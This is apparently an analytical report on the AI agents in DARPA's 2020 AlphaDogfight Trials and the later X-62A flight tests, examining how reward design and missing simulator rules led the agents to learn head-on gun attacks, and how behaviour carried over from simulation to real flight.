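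Falco flew millions of simulated dogfights in about five weeks of training, not the widely quoted 4 billion. *AI Versus Ace* gives 4 billion dogfights and equates them with roughly 12 years of experience, which would make the average dogfight last a tenth of a second. Darcey explained in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the 4 billion were steps of simulated time, each of which he thought lasted a tenth of a second. That comes to 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years, enough for between 6 and 7 million fights averaging a minute each. Darcey himself put the total at 31 years of flight time, which would take nearly 10 billion such steps. No public source reconciles the 12.7 years with the 31, but either would amount to millions of fights.

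Heron started with soft actor-critic, as Lockheed Martin did. Darcey told Overt Defense that performance then stopped improving, and that in February or March 2020 the company switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and largely restarted training. PPO learns from recent flights by the current policy and limits how far each update can change that policy. Darcey did not say why it worked better. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also found that PPO beat soft actor-critic, which did worst in its air combat simulation, and suggests a possible reason. Soft actor-critic learns from a memory of past steps, many of which may come from fights against opponents that have since changed their tactics. This would matter in self-play, where the opponents keep improving, though Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN still came second using soft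 actor-critic.

Falco trained against opponents from a league of 102 agents, which Darcey compared to the one used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II. Bell told Aviation Week that Heron's league mixed agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, whereas a store like APL's holds earlier versions of one agent. He credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met, including Banger.

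The reward, in Darcey's account, was simple. It rested on the track angle and the distance to the target, with "some other things" built on those. He did not give the formula. A recent reward of the same general kind shows what follows from these two ingredients. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which trains teams of aircraft to fight with missiles, includes the term

(1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D),

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance and D is the maximum range. An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy from half the maximum range earns 0.61 per step, whether the enemy is flying away or coming straight back at it. If Falco's main terms worked like this, they did not distinguish a frontal attack from an attack from behind. Designers can still choose otherwise: *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control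 and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) pays its simulated F-16 for keeping a good pursuit position behind the opponent.

A reward that does not depend on the direction of attack permits head-on attacks, but Darcey thinks the league made them advantageous. He told Overt Defense that as the agents improved at basic fighter manoeuvres, they became so hard to track from behind that many fights ended in draws. The agents that kept winning opened with a head-on shot and then tried to set up another, and Heron selected those agents. By his account, nobody told the agents to shoot on the first pass, and Heron did not know beforehand that they would.

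This is a developer's reconstruction, and Heron has published no experiment that tests it. It is plausible, and if it is right, the tactic was harder to foresee than the shooters' behaviour in PHANG-MAN. Heron could have seen from the reward and the scoring rules that a head-on attack was available and unpunished. To predict that it would become the dominant tactic, Heron would also have had to expect its agents to become good enough to stop each other from attacking from behind. Falco also kept its older skills. Darcey says that when Banger or Lockheed Martin's agent declined the head-on pass, Falco could get behind them and shoot from there.

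Bell gave another clue to the reward in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. Falco put equal weight on damaging the opponent and on limiting its own risk, and would take a neutral head-on pass if it had a 51% chance of a kill. The second statement follows from the first. Suppose that a kill is worth 1, being killed costs w, and breaking off is worth 0. If the agent kills with probability p and otherwise dies, the pass is worth

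p − w(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is greater than w/(1 + w). With equal weights, w is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the designers count their own aircraft as worth twice the enemy's, it rises to 67%, and at nine times to 90%. The sum leaves out passes that both sides survive, and Falco need not have computed any such probability explicitly. But it shows how one number in a reward could turn a very aggressive agent into a cautious one. Bell told Sandboxx News that Heron could adjust Falco to put more weight on its own safety, which might make pilots more comfortable with it.

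Heron has not published the full reward and its weights, the make-up of the league or test results like those for PHANG-MAN. In the statement DIGIT quotes, the company mentions only "a novel training pipeline, and other innovations". Heron's own engineers replayed Falco's flights in a visual analysis tool and held debriefings with a subcontractor to find faults in its flying, according to Host. To predict Falco's tactics, an outside reviewer would have needed at least the reward code and a sample of those replays.

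## The head-on gun attack in the 2020 final

Heron disclosed few details of Falco's training, but the final was public. The eight teams' agents flew against APL's programs on 18 August 2020 and against each other on 19 August. On the last day, the top four met in knockout matches of 20 fights each, all from neutral starts, and the winner then fought Banger five times. DeMay and colleagues give the results.

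| Match on 20 August 2020 | Kills by the winner | Kills by the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN against PhysicsAI | 13 | 2 |
| Heron's Falco against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17 | 2 |
| Falco against PHANG-MAN | 16 | 4 |
| Falco against Banger | 5 | 0 |

Two evenly matched agents would give Falco a score of 16–4 or better less than 1% of the time, so it was almost certainly the stronger of the two under these rules. The match against Banger was much shorter. A pilot with a 45% chance of winning each fight would still lose all five about once in 20 matches. The count of hits is more telling. The Navy squadron commander who wrote about the match for The War Zone counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. (Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, gives the score of the match as 15–0, which appears to be this count of gun attacks and not of fights.)

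Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. If that tally covers all three days, a quarter of those losses came in its 20 fights with PHANG-MAN.

### What the attack looked like

Falco turned towards its opponent as soon as a fight began, flew straight at it with its nose on the target, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision in the fights between programs. That is about three times the wingspan of an F-16, and two aircraft closing at 1,500 feet per second cover that distance in a fifteenth of a second.

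Falco may have turned away late in the pass to gain position rather than out of caution. The simulated gun did no damage inside 500 feet, so Falco gained nothing by keeping its nose on the opponent at closer range, and turning then would have given it a better start on the next pass.

The merge is pilots' term for the moment when two aircraft pass each other. DeMay and colleagues write that Falco beat Banger with "quick kills at the merge", while Sandboxx News describes Falco wearing him down over a series of looping merges. The second description fits the numbers better. There were fifteen gun attacks in five fights, an average of three per fight, and under the damage formula even a perfect pass at 1,500 feet per second leaves the opponent alive. The match was still quick, lasting about ten minutes in total.

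Besides the frontal shooting, the Navy commander was impressed that Falco rarely wasted energy (the speed and height that an aircraft can trade for each other) and could hold very hard turns indefinitely. These abilities mattered in the last fight, but not much in the first four.

### The fifth fight

After four defeats, Banger said that the standard things fighter pilots do weren't working. The Next Web reports that he had noticed he was losing much of his health in the first turn, and told the audience he would try to get in close or stay outside the area in front of Falco's nose. He then manoeuvred aggressively out of plane, climbing or diving across the attacker's turn instead of turning in the same plane. An attacker has to correct its aim in two directions at once to follow this. Banger survived the early merges for the first time.

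He also took the fight lower, which Aviation Week describes as an attempt to use the minimum altitude against Falco. Heron's earlier agents would often have flown below that limit, but Falco stayed above.

The two aircraft ended up circling at 9 g. In a fight like this, the winner is the one whose nose comes round the circle faster. For a level turn at a load of n g and a speed of v, the rate of turn is

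g√(n² − 1) / v,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 9 g, an aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour turns through 22.5 degrees per second, and one flying at 550 turns through 20.5. After ten seconds the slower aircraft has gained 20 degrees. Both sides had the same F-16 with the same limits, so small errors in speed could decide the fight, and a program that receives its exact speed as a number should make fewer of them than a pilot who has to glance at a gauge.

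Banger had found a way to spoil the head-on attack, but Falco got behind him and won from that classic position. The commentator put Falco "just inside of 3,000 feet" as it lined up the kill. Under the damage formula, an aircraft loses only 4% of its health per second at 2,900 feet, so either Falco closed in further or Banger had already lost most of his health at the merges.

### PHANG-MAN's match against a pilot

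The other three semi-finalists could also fly against a human. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report that PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, though they do not name the pilot. PHANG-MAN took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited mistakes that left the pilot in a worse position.

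PHANG-MAN lost to Falco despite scoring 7% more shots, because it took them from farther away, where they did less damage. One second of steady aim removes 0.4 of an opponent's health at 2,000 feet and 0.8 at 1,000. Pope and colleagues add that when PHANG-MAN survived the first nose-to-nose exchange, it generally gained an advantageous position and kept it. It may therefore have been the better dogfighter in the traditional sense, but most of the fights ended before this could affect the result.

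### The rules that the simulation left out

The 500-foot and 135-degree limits in US training rules would have stopped nearly all of these attacks. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* has similar rules for student pilots on the T-45C jet trainer. They must keep a 500-foot "bubble" around the aircraft at all times and stop tracking a target with the gun inside 1,000 feet, and they may not make head-on gun attacks. Before a head-on pass, each pilot gives way to the right unless the two are already set to pass on the other side. If anyone breaks a rule, a pilot calls "knock it off" and the fight ends.

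These rules are old; a supplement the U.S. Air Force (1998) issued for its Pacific units already refers to a 500-foot minimum attack range. They are compulsory, but only in training. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), the general rulebook for training flights, covers practice against targets in the air and on the ground. A new edition came out six weeks before the final.

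The main reason for the separation rule is that people judge closing speed badly. Another U.S. Navy training text says so, and advises each pilot to assume that the other can't see him. The Center for Public Integrity gives a second reason, which would also apply in war: a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine.

The limit on angle addresses the risk of collision. If an attacker points at a target that is crossing in front, the target will have moved on by the time the attacker gets there. At 135 degrees off the tail, a target flying at 750 feet per second moves sideways by about 530 feet every second, relative to the line between the two aircraft. At 180 degrees it doesn't move sideways, so an attacker who points at it is also on a collision course.

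The angle limit would have ruled out the head-on shot, and the separation rule would have made it nearly worthless even without the angle limit. An attacker flying at 750 feet per second straight at an opponent who has the same speed and doesn't turn would have to break off at about 2,800 feet to pass 500 feet clear, even if it could start a 9 g turn instantly. By then it would have removed less than 1% of the opponent's health, compared with 83% for a complete pass. If the opponent turned away just as hard in the other direction, the attacker could wait until a little over 2,000 feet and remove about an eighth. Real aircraft take time to build up to 9 g, so they would have to break off earlier and would do less damage.

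Javorsek's remark that both aircraft routinely broke the limits doesn't show that Banger had abandoned his training. Whenever Falco flew within 500 feet of Banger, both aircraft broke the separation limit, whatever Banger intended. The angle limit applies to each pilot's own shots, and Banger never got a valid one.

### Aim, missing rules or a fault in the simulator

The people involved have pointed to three causes: Falco's aim, helped by perfect information; the missing rules; and some unnoticed quirk of the simulator. The missing rules help to explain why an agent would attack head-on, while Falco's aim helps to explain why the attack succeeded. A simulator quirk could explain either.

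Falco beat PHANG-MAN 16–4. Both agents had exact information and flew in the same simulator, and neither had years of safety training to overcome, so none of these factors can explain the score. Heron's Bell attributes it to Falco's steadier aim. Pope and colleagues attribute it to range, because PHANG-MAN broke off early and shot from farther out. The two accounts seem to conflict, because an agent with worse aim should not score more shots. They can both be right if an aircraft that loses its target and finds it again is counted as having taken two shots. Otherwise, the shot count supports the explanation based on range, and Falco won mainly because it kept closing in.

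The causes of Falco's success are harder to separate against a human. Falco aimed better than Banger, but it also knew exactly where Banger was, and it is impossible to tell from the match how much its better aim depended on that information. A test could give Falco slightly wrong or late positions and measure how quickly its hits declined. The decline could be steep, because Falco had little margin for error at short range.

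The missing rules probably hurt Banger too, because he had cautious habits, which he blamed on training. The Navy commander agrees that few pilots habitually shoot on the way into a merge, because they can't practise it. But the missing rules can't fully explain the 5–0 score. Falco won the fifth fight from behind, and some of PHANG-MAN's successful shots came from the side, where the angle limit would often have allowed them. A rematch with the rules enforced on both sides would show how much they mattered, as would a match against pilots who had spent a few weeks practising frontal shots in the simulator. Verdict reports that DARPA planned to let other pilots fly against its agents at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which would at least have shown whether the result was specific to Banger.

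After the match, Javorsek said that the agent might have been latching onto "some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered, and that there had been "some peculiar behaviours". He also told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust a result from simulation alone. An artefact in this sense would be an unintended error, such as an aircraft that turns better in the simulator than in the air. The damage cone and the lack of a collision penalty are different, because APL chose the cone and the published rules show that collisions carried no penalty.

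Verdict states that the simulated F-16 could not turn harder than a real one, which would rule out the most obvious error of this kind. More importantly, the known rules can explain the tactic without a hidden error, because they made a head-on pass available, quick and unpunished. An artefact is therefore less likely, but still possible. Two agents used the same attack, but this doesn't make an artefact less likely, because both had trained in the same simulator and could have found the same flaw.

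Lockheed Martin's engineers found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 steps per second, these differences grew until some wins turned into losses. That is a good reason to distrust the result of any single fight, but it is hard to see how rounding errors would favour attacks from the front over attacks from behind. Detecting an artefact that did favour frontal attacks would require running the same agents in a simulator that someone else had written, or in a real aircraft.

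On balance, the scoring and the lack of penalties are enough to explain why the agents attacked head-on. Their aim and exact information probably explain most of their success against humans. The pilots' habits probably contributed too, but nobody has measured how much each factor mattered.

### Did anyone expect it?

Two companies separately built agents with different designs and rewards, and both agents attacked from the front. This suggests that the attack resulted from the game's rules rather than an accident of Heron's training. If so, a careful reader of those rules could have predicted it.

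The two agents weren't fully independent. Both teams had received the same practice opponents from APL, and their agents had met in the extra round in May 2020. Pope and colleagues also mention that some of PHANG-MAN's training opponents were "meant to mimic the behavior of other competitors' agents". If Falco was among those imitated, PHANG-MAN may have learned to fight head-on by practising against the imitation. Lockheed Martin had also built one of PHANG-MAN's three policies for aggressive frontal and side shots. The finalists were also the best two of eight agents, and neither DeMay and colleagues nor Pope and colleagues report how often the other six attacked from the front. If they seldom did, the attack may be advantageous in this game only for agents that can already aim well.

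Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anyone can do the arithmetic of a head-on pass from the rules the teams had in 2019, but it looks worth doing only because of what happened in the final. A reviewer with the same rules might just as well have predicted an agent that lured its opponents into the ground, fired from 2,900 feet, or circled for 300 seconds to secure a draw. An honest forecast in 2019 would have been a short list of possible tactics that included the head-on attack. That list would have been enough to warn a safety pilot, but Heron couldn't have used it to predict how its agent would win.

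Statements made in advance would be better evidence, but there are few. Darcey says that Heron did not know its agents would shoot on the first pass. Pope and colleagues write that their aggressive shooter did better "as expected" in head-to-head fights from offensive starting positions, which suggests that Lockheed Martin had some idea of what it was building, but they published this after the event. Shortly before Banger's match, Justin Mock, one of DARPA's commentators, predicted "a really close fight". After the result, on the same day, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, wrote on Twitter that it was no surprise and that humans had never had a chance. The Next Web quotes both, but they were talking about who would win rather than how.

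Banger is the only person who certainly knew about the attack before he faced it, because he had watched Falco's earlier fights. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he tried to evade it from the start. He still lost four fights before he found a way to delay it.

### An old shot that pilots avoid

The Center for Public Integrity called Falco's game plan "unimaginable for human pilots". Scharre, a defence analyst, writes more cautiously that Falco fought differently from a human and learned to do so on its own. He counts the frontal gunshot among the tactics that superhuman precision makes possible, and quotes a fighter pilot who called such shots "almost impossible" for people.

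Pilots had imagined the head-on gun attack and banned it in training because students would otherwise try it. The Navy's T-45C text also warns that the habit of staying 500 feet away could be dangerous in war, since a pilot who keeps that distance in a head-on pass may fly into the enemy's "weapons envelope", the region where the enemy's weapons can hit. This warning covers any weapon that works from the front, including missiles. But nobody had seen a fighter that could make the head-on gun shot reliably and would open almost every fight with it.

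Human pilots avoid head-on gun attacks because they are banned in training and because, as the Navy commander says, it is hard to aim while trying not to hit the other aircraft. Aiming and avoiding a collision were much less of a problem in the Trials, which used a damage cone and did not penalise collisions.

This also casts doubt on the common description of Falco as having no instinct for self-preservation. By Bell's account, Falco did take its own risk into account. Its dives at the opponent's nose fit this account if gunfire and the ground were the only risks it had learned to avoid. Bell also told Sandboxx News that a tactic isn't ineffective just because it scares human pilots. That is true, but this one scares them partly because of the chance of a collision, which the simulator did not test.

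A pilot advising the Trials in 2019 could therefore have identified Falco's attack in advance without inventing a new manoeuvre, by checking whether the simulator penalised what each training rule was meant to prevent. This would have taken an afternoon. It would have shown that the simulator penalised neither entering the 500-foot bubble nor taking head-on gun shots, so an agent had no reason to avoid the attack. It would not have shown that an agent could aim well enough to win with it, and pilots' experience of the shot suggested otherwise.

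## What changed when the agents flew a real aircraft

Collisions had no consequences in the simulated Trials, but a collision in the X-62A could kill its two crew members and the pilot of the other jet. ACE therefore could not let its agents fly at an opponent's nose as Falco had. Real flight also offered a way to check Javorsek's worry that a tactic might be a digital artefact, because a tactic that exploits an error in the simulator should stop working in the air. The military has published how many flights it made and how close the aircraft came to each other, but little about how the agents fought.

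### How an agent flies the X-62A

The crew takes off manually. In 2025 tests, Test Pilot School students then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet connected to the aircraft and pressed "go", according to the magazine Aerospace America. The safety pilot sits in the back. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the front seat usually goes to an engineer who runs the simulation systems or oversees the agent. Independent monitors can also switch the agent off, according to The Air Current.

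ACE's agents sent requests for stick, rudder and throttle to the aircraft's computerised flight control system, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A pilot who moves the stick is making the same kind of request. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the F-16's designers gave up some natural stability to make it more agile. If something tips the nose, the aircraft does not settle back on its own, so the flight control system corrects it constantly. PHANG-MAN's commands in the Trials had also gone to a flight control system, though a simulated one, so the move to a real jet probably did not require a new set of controls.

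The X-62A uses computers to imitate other aircraft. *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, a USAF Test Pilot School briefing from before the 2022 upgrade, shows how these computers combine cockpit inputs with sensor readings to calculate commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces.

The agent also has to know where its opponent is, and in the Trials the simulator gave it the exact position. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that in ACE's flights the agent received all the data it needed from the other aircraft and none from sensors. An enemy would not provide this data, which came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might produce megabits every second. The flights of 2022 and 2023 therefore kept much of the good information that had favoured the head-on attack, though nobody has published how accurate or how recent it was. At 2,000 feet, an error of 10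 feet would still have left the opponent well inside the Trials' cone, which was 70 feet wide at that distance.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and one of the laboratory's own programmes. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents, and the laboratory's agents fought theirs beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. According to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours in total.

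Each team first flew its agent in a software simulation, then ran it on the aircraft's hardware with the flight still simulated, and only then flew it in the air. Search reports that learning ACE's software alone often took a team months. A joint team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a new type of neural network to fly the jet within six months, while other ACE teams could take years. ACE also fixed in advance what an agent could observe, which controls it had, what task it faced and how it trained. Search describes this as a handicap for research, but it should have made the agents easier to predict.

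Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives some of the standards for readiness. The company expected an agent to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began at an advantage, and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed. These figures would not have shown which tactic the agent used, so a reviewer would still have had to watch the fights.

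Defense News lists test periods in December 2022, April 2023 and two weeks of September 2023. ACE made 21 test flights over that time, and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but a Defense Department update reported by DefenseScoop extends the count to September 2023. The laboratory's 12 flights include some from its own programme, so they may not be the first 12 of the 21.

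The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much the agents' behaviour changed. Retraining can give an agent a new policy without altering any code, because the policy is stored as numbers. A thousand changed lines might also affect only how the software exchanges data with the jet. Still, nearly 4,800 changed lines per flight is a lot, so a tactic an agent showed in December 2022 is weak evidence of what its successor did the following September.

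In the September flights, the X-62A first defended itself against a crewed F-16, then attacked it, and finally met it nose-to-nose. Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably their closing speed, with each flying at about 600, because a fighter pulling 9 g at 1,200 miles per hour would turn in a circle about four miles across, too wide for a dogfight. Defense News, however, reports 1,200 miles per hour as the speed of the jets, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives their speed as Mach 2, twice the speed of sound.

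At that closing speed, 1,760 feet per second, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Under the Trials' damage formula, a perfectly aimed pass removes 71% of an opponent's health if it continues to 500 feet, but only 11% if it ends at 2,000. Nobody has said whether ACE used the same formula in flight. If it did, an agent that stayed 2,000 feet away would have lost most of the damage that made the head-on attack effective in 2020.

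Tests continued in 2024. On 2 May, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

### Where flight and simulation differed

According to DARPA, Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE during these flights, said the December 2022 tests had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The agency has not published a list of these differences. The most specific example comes from Shield AI, whose account of a fault is more believable because the company has an interest in making its agents look good.

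In early test flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively when setting up a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

Shield AI does not give the rule. If it allowed an agent to close by, say, a tenth of the remaining distance per second, the limit would be 300 feet per second at 3,000 feet and 100 at 1,000. An attacker behind its target could obey by flying slightly faster than the target and gradually slowing down, and would take 11 seconds to get from 3,000 feet to 1,000. Two fighters facing each other could not obey without almost stopping in the air, so a rule like this, applied at every angle, would in effect ban head-on gun attacks. But the rule may have applied only to attacks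 from behind, which is what Shield AI's phrase "more stable approaches" sounds like.

This fault was fairly easy to foresee. Shield AI had bought Heron, whose agent beat PHANG-MAN largely by closing in further, and Lockheed Martin's engineers had needed a special penalty to keep one of their policies from overshooting. But nobody is frightened in a simulator, so it took pilots in a real cockpit to judge how close was too close.

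Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations also lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane", and engineers added these before the flights. Verdict stated that the simulated F-16 could turn no harder than a real one. The two accounts can both be true, because a fighter's structure must also survive other loads, such as those from a fast roll during a hard turn.

The agents may also have been unable to turn as quickly in the air as their predecessors did in the Trials. The Test Pilot School's old briefing gives a limit of 6.8 g for the jet while its simulation system is engaged. At the same speed, an aircraft turns about a quarter more slowly at 6.8 g than at 9 g. The Air Force replaced that system before ACE's flights, so the limit may have changed. If it did not, an agent that had learned to win long circling fights at 9 g, as Falco did against Banger, would have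 lost them to a standard F-16.

Lockheed Martin tried to prepare its agents for differences between simulation and real flight that it could not list in advance. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, its engineers worked with Test Pilot School students on agents that evade simulated missiles. They varied the simulations at random during training so that the agents would not learn to fly in only one set of conditions. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America they hoped the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range of these variations.

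An agent trained this way can't rely on a quirk that appears in only a few versions of the simulation, so the method gives some protection against the artefacts that worried Javorsek. But it doesn't help with a feature that every version shares. If no version penalises collisions, the agent will learn that they carry no penalty, however much the engineers vary the wind.

Dozens of agents entered Have Remy's simulations, and the best moved up to more detailed ones. At least five went on to fly a real aircraft, in about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 separate trials, or "test points", within those flights and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". Wang and Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, agree that the skills carried over. The team also tested software that checks whether an agent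 behaves in flight as it did in simulation, but Lockheed Martin's announcement gives no figures for how closely the two matched. A survival rate would not have shown this, because some of the simulated missiles were impossible to evade.

### How rounding reversed a fight

Even if a simulator reproduced the aircraft perfectly, an agent could behave differently in flight because it runs on a different computer. Lockheed Martin's team saw a similar effect in simulation when it moved PHANG-MAN from the machines that had trained it to others with a different type of graphics processor. Each output changed by only about a millionth, but these differences reversed the outcomes of some fights. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but did not confirm it.

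A difference this small matters because the agent reacts to its own results. A slightly different input puts the aircraft in a slightly different place, which changes the next input, and this repeats 50 times a second. If the difference grew by 5% at each step, it would be about 11 times larger after one second, which is still negligible. After five seconds it would be about 0.2, a tenth of the full travel of a control that runs from −1 to 1. Near the end of a head-on pass, a much smaller difference could decide which aircraft keeps the other in the cone.

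To keep the simulations on the two processors identical, the team cut the numbers that described the situation to six decimal places and the control outputs to two, and trained all the policies that way. For example, if one processor gives a control output of 0.4312345 and the other gives 0.4312355, both become 0.43. The coarser controls did no obvious harm, since the version the team entered in the final used them and was the best of the 13.

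Truncation cannot guarantee agreement, however. An output of 0.4299999 becomes 0.42, while one of 0.4300009 becomes 0.43, so a difference of a millionth becomes one of a hundredth. If outputs are spread evenly, about one in 10,000 pairs that differ by a millionth will fall on opposite sides of a boundary like this. PHANG-MAN produced 200 outputs a second, 50 for each of four controls, so such a mismatch would occur about once every 50 seconds, or less often if the agent frequently held its controls at full travel. On these assumptions, a ten-second fight would match exactly about four times in five, and a 300-second fight almost never.

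Engineers usually call a test repeatable if the same inputs give the same result. Tests of an agent like PHANG-MAN are repeatable in this sense only on the same type of processor, so a test on the training computers does not fully replace one on the aircraft's computer. Flight tests are never repeatable in this sense, because the wind, the fuel load and the opponent's flying never repeat to within a millionth. Tests can still reproduce frequencies, such as how often an agent that starts from a given position wins or shoots from the front.

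Measuring how often an agent uses a tactic takes many fights. If an agent makes no head-on attack in 20 fights, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A simulator can run thousands of fights overnight, while an aircraft can fly perhaps 20 trials in a flight. Flight tests are therefore better suited to checking the simulator than to discovering rare tactics. Lockheed Martin says it could recreate in simulation what its Have Remy agents had done in the air, which would let engineers investigate an odd manoeuvre afterwards.

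The rounding problem is less serious for predicting the type of tactic an agent will use. It changed who won some of PHANG-MAN's fights, but Pope and colleagues do not report that it changed how the agent tended to attack.

### What is public about tactics in flight

There is no public evidence that an agent has made a head-on gun attack in a real aircraft. Hefron would not tell Air & Space Forces Magazine the outcomes of the September 2023 dogfights because they are classified. Valpiani told Defense News about nose-to-nose passes, but two aircraft can pass nose-to-nose without either taking a shot.

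One statement suggests that the head-on attack may have disappeared. In a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone, a project member says the test campaign had "no violations of the training rules". If those rules included the usual limit of 135 degrees, the agents cannot have fired from head-on, even with a simulated gun. The speaker did not list the rules, and a test programme may use its own. But DefenseScoop reports that ACE had trained and tested its agents to comply with the training rules, so the attack's disappearance would not be surprising.

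Kendall said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not make clear whether he meant flights, simulations or both. He attributed the wins to reaction time, which he gave as a few tenths of a second for the best pilots and a microsecond for the AI. The agents of 2020 could not have reacted that fast, because they issued a command only every 20 to 100 milliseconds. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that its agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Measuring such a rate would take thousands of fights, so he was presumably talking about simulation.

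The best public evidence of an unfamiliar learned manoeuvre in flight comes from Have Remy, which did not involve dogfights. Wu told Aerospace America that the agents mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but at times did things he didn't recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. Wang, who was in the front seat and called the flight "extremely nauseating", recalled one left turn in which the agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The crew floated against their straps as the jet swung left and went into a dive.

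Pushing the stick forward moves an aircraft towards its belly, which faces left when the right wing is down, so the push turns the aircraft left. This may also be quicker than first rolling all the way over to the left. Pilots avoid the manoeuvre because people tolerate negative g badly. Like the toy case in the first section, where nothing discouraged a violent pull-out, the agent had no reason to avoid it unless its reward penalised negative g. Nobody has published Have Remy's reward, so this is only a likely explanation.

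It is harder to establish whether the team foresaw the manoeuvre. Test Pilot School students had sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the evasions they expected to fly. If this turn had appeared there, the team could have known about it before take-off, but the simulator stayed on the ground and could not reproduce the floating that made this learned tactic uncomfortable for the crew.

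### Live sensors and longer ranges

In the HAVE HEAT intercepts of April 2026, the agent no longer relied on data from the target and instead used the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor carried under the aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Lockheed Martin (2026) reports three months of integration and ground tests and 27 successful intercepts, but not how many attempts failed or whether the target, a T-38, tried to escape. Also in April, a parallel series called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested other equipment and safety rules on the X-62A.

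An infrared sensor measures direction well but, unlike radar, does not measure distance directly. This would matter a great deal in a head-on gun attack, where the attacker needs the direction to aim and the distance to know when to break off. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, a 500-foot error in distance would put the break-off wrong by a third of a second. Search adds that infrared sensors can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky, and that without satellite navigation an aircraft's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles or more per hour. An agent that had learned to rely on exact numbers might fly badly with data like these, or might learn to keep its distance. According to Kohler, the X-62A is due to receive a radar and more computing power, which would let engineers test this.

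DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), addresses combat beyond visual range. Search describes its plan as several agents fighting together with incomplete information, in conditions that increasingly differ from those in training. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. At such distances, steady aim with a gun no longer decides the fight. Success depends more on when to fire a missile and when to turn away, and therefore on how the simulator models missiles and sensors. Designers who make simulated missiles too accurate, or penalise firing them too lightly, could expect tactics that exploit this, as the Trials' agents exploited the cone.

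A related Air Force programme, VENOM, is converting six ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for agents. Unlike the X-62A in ACE, these aircraft are meant to give the agent a picture of the fight drawn from an operational fighter's sensors. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German software company Helsing flew an AI agent in a Gripen E and went straight to combat beyond visual range. The Gripen E has one seat, so the supervising pilot was alone on board, whereas the X-62A carries two people.

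The Air Force wants to apply what it learns to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters. Copp reports plans for more than 1,000 of them, with the first in operation by 2028. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) expects the first generation to take off, patrol along set routes and release weapons when tasked, and only later models to evade missiles autonomously. The first uncrewed jets may therefore have little use for learned dogfighting tactics.

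## Predicting which tactics training will produce

Training had fixed the policy behind the Have Remy turn long before the X-62A's crew floated against their straps in it. Engineers who want to know about a tactic before a flight test can study the reward before training begins, attack the finished agent in simulation, analyse its choices, or ask pilots what they expect it to do.

### Reading the reward for gaps

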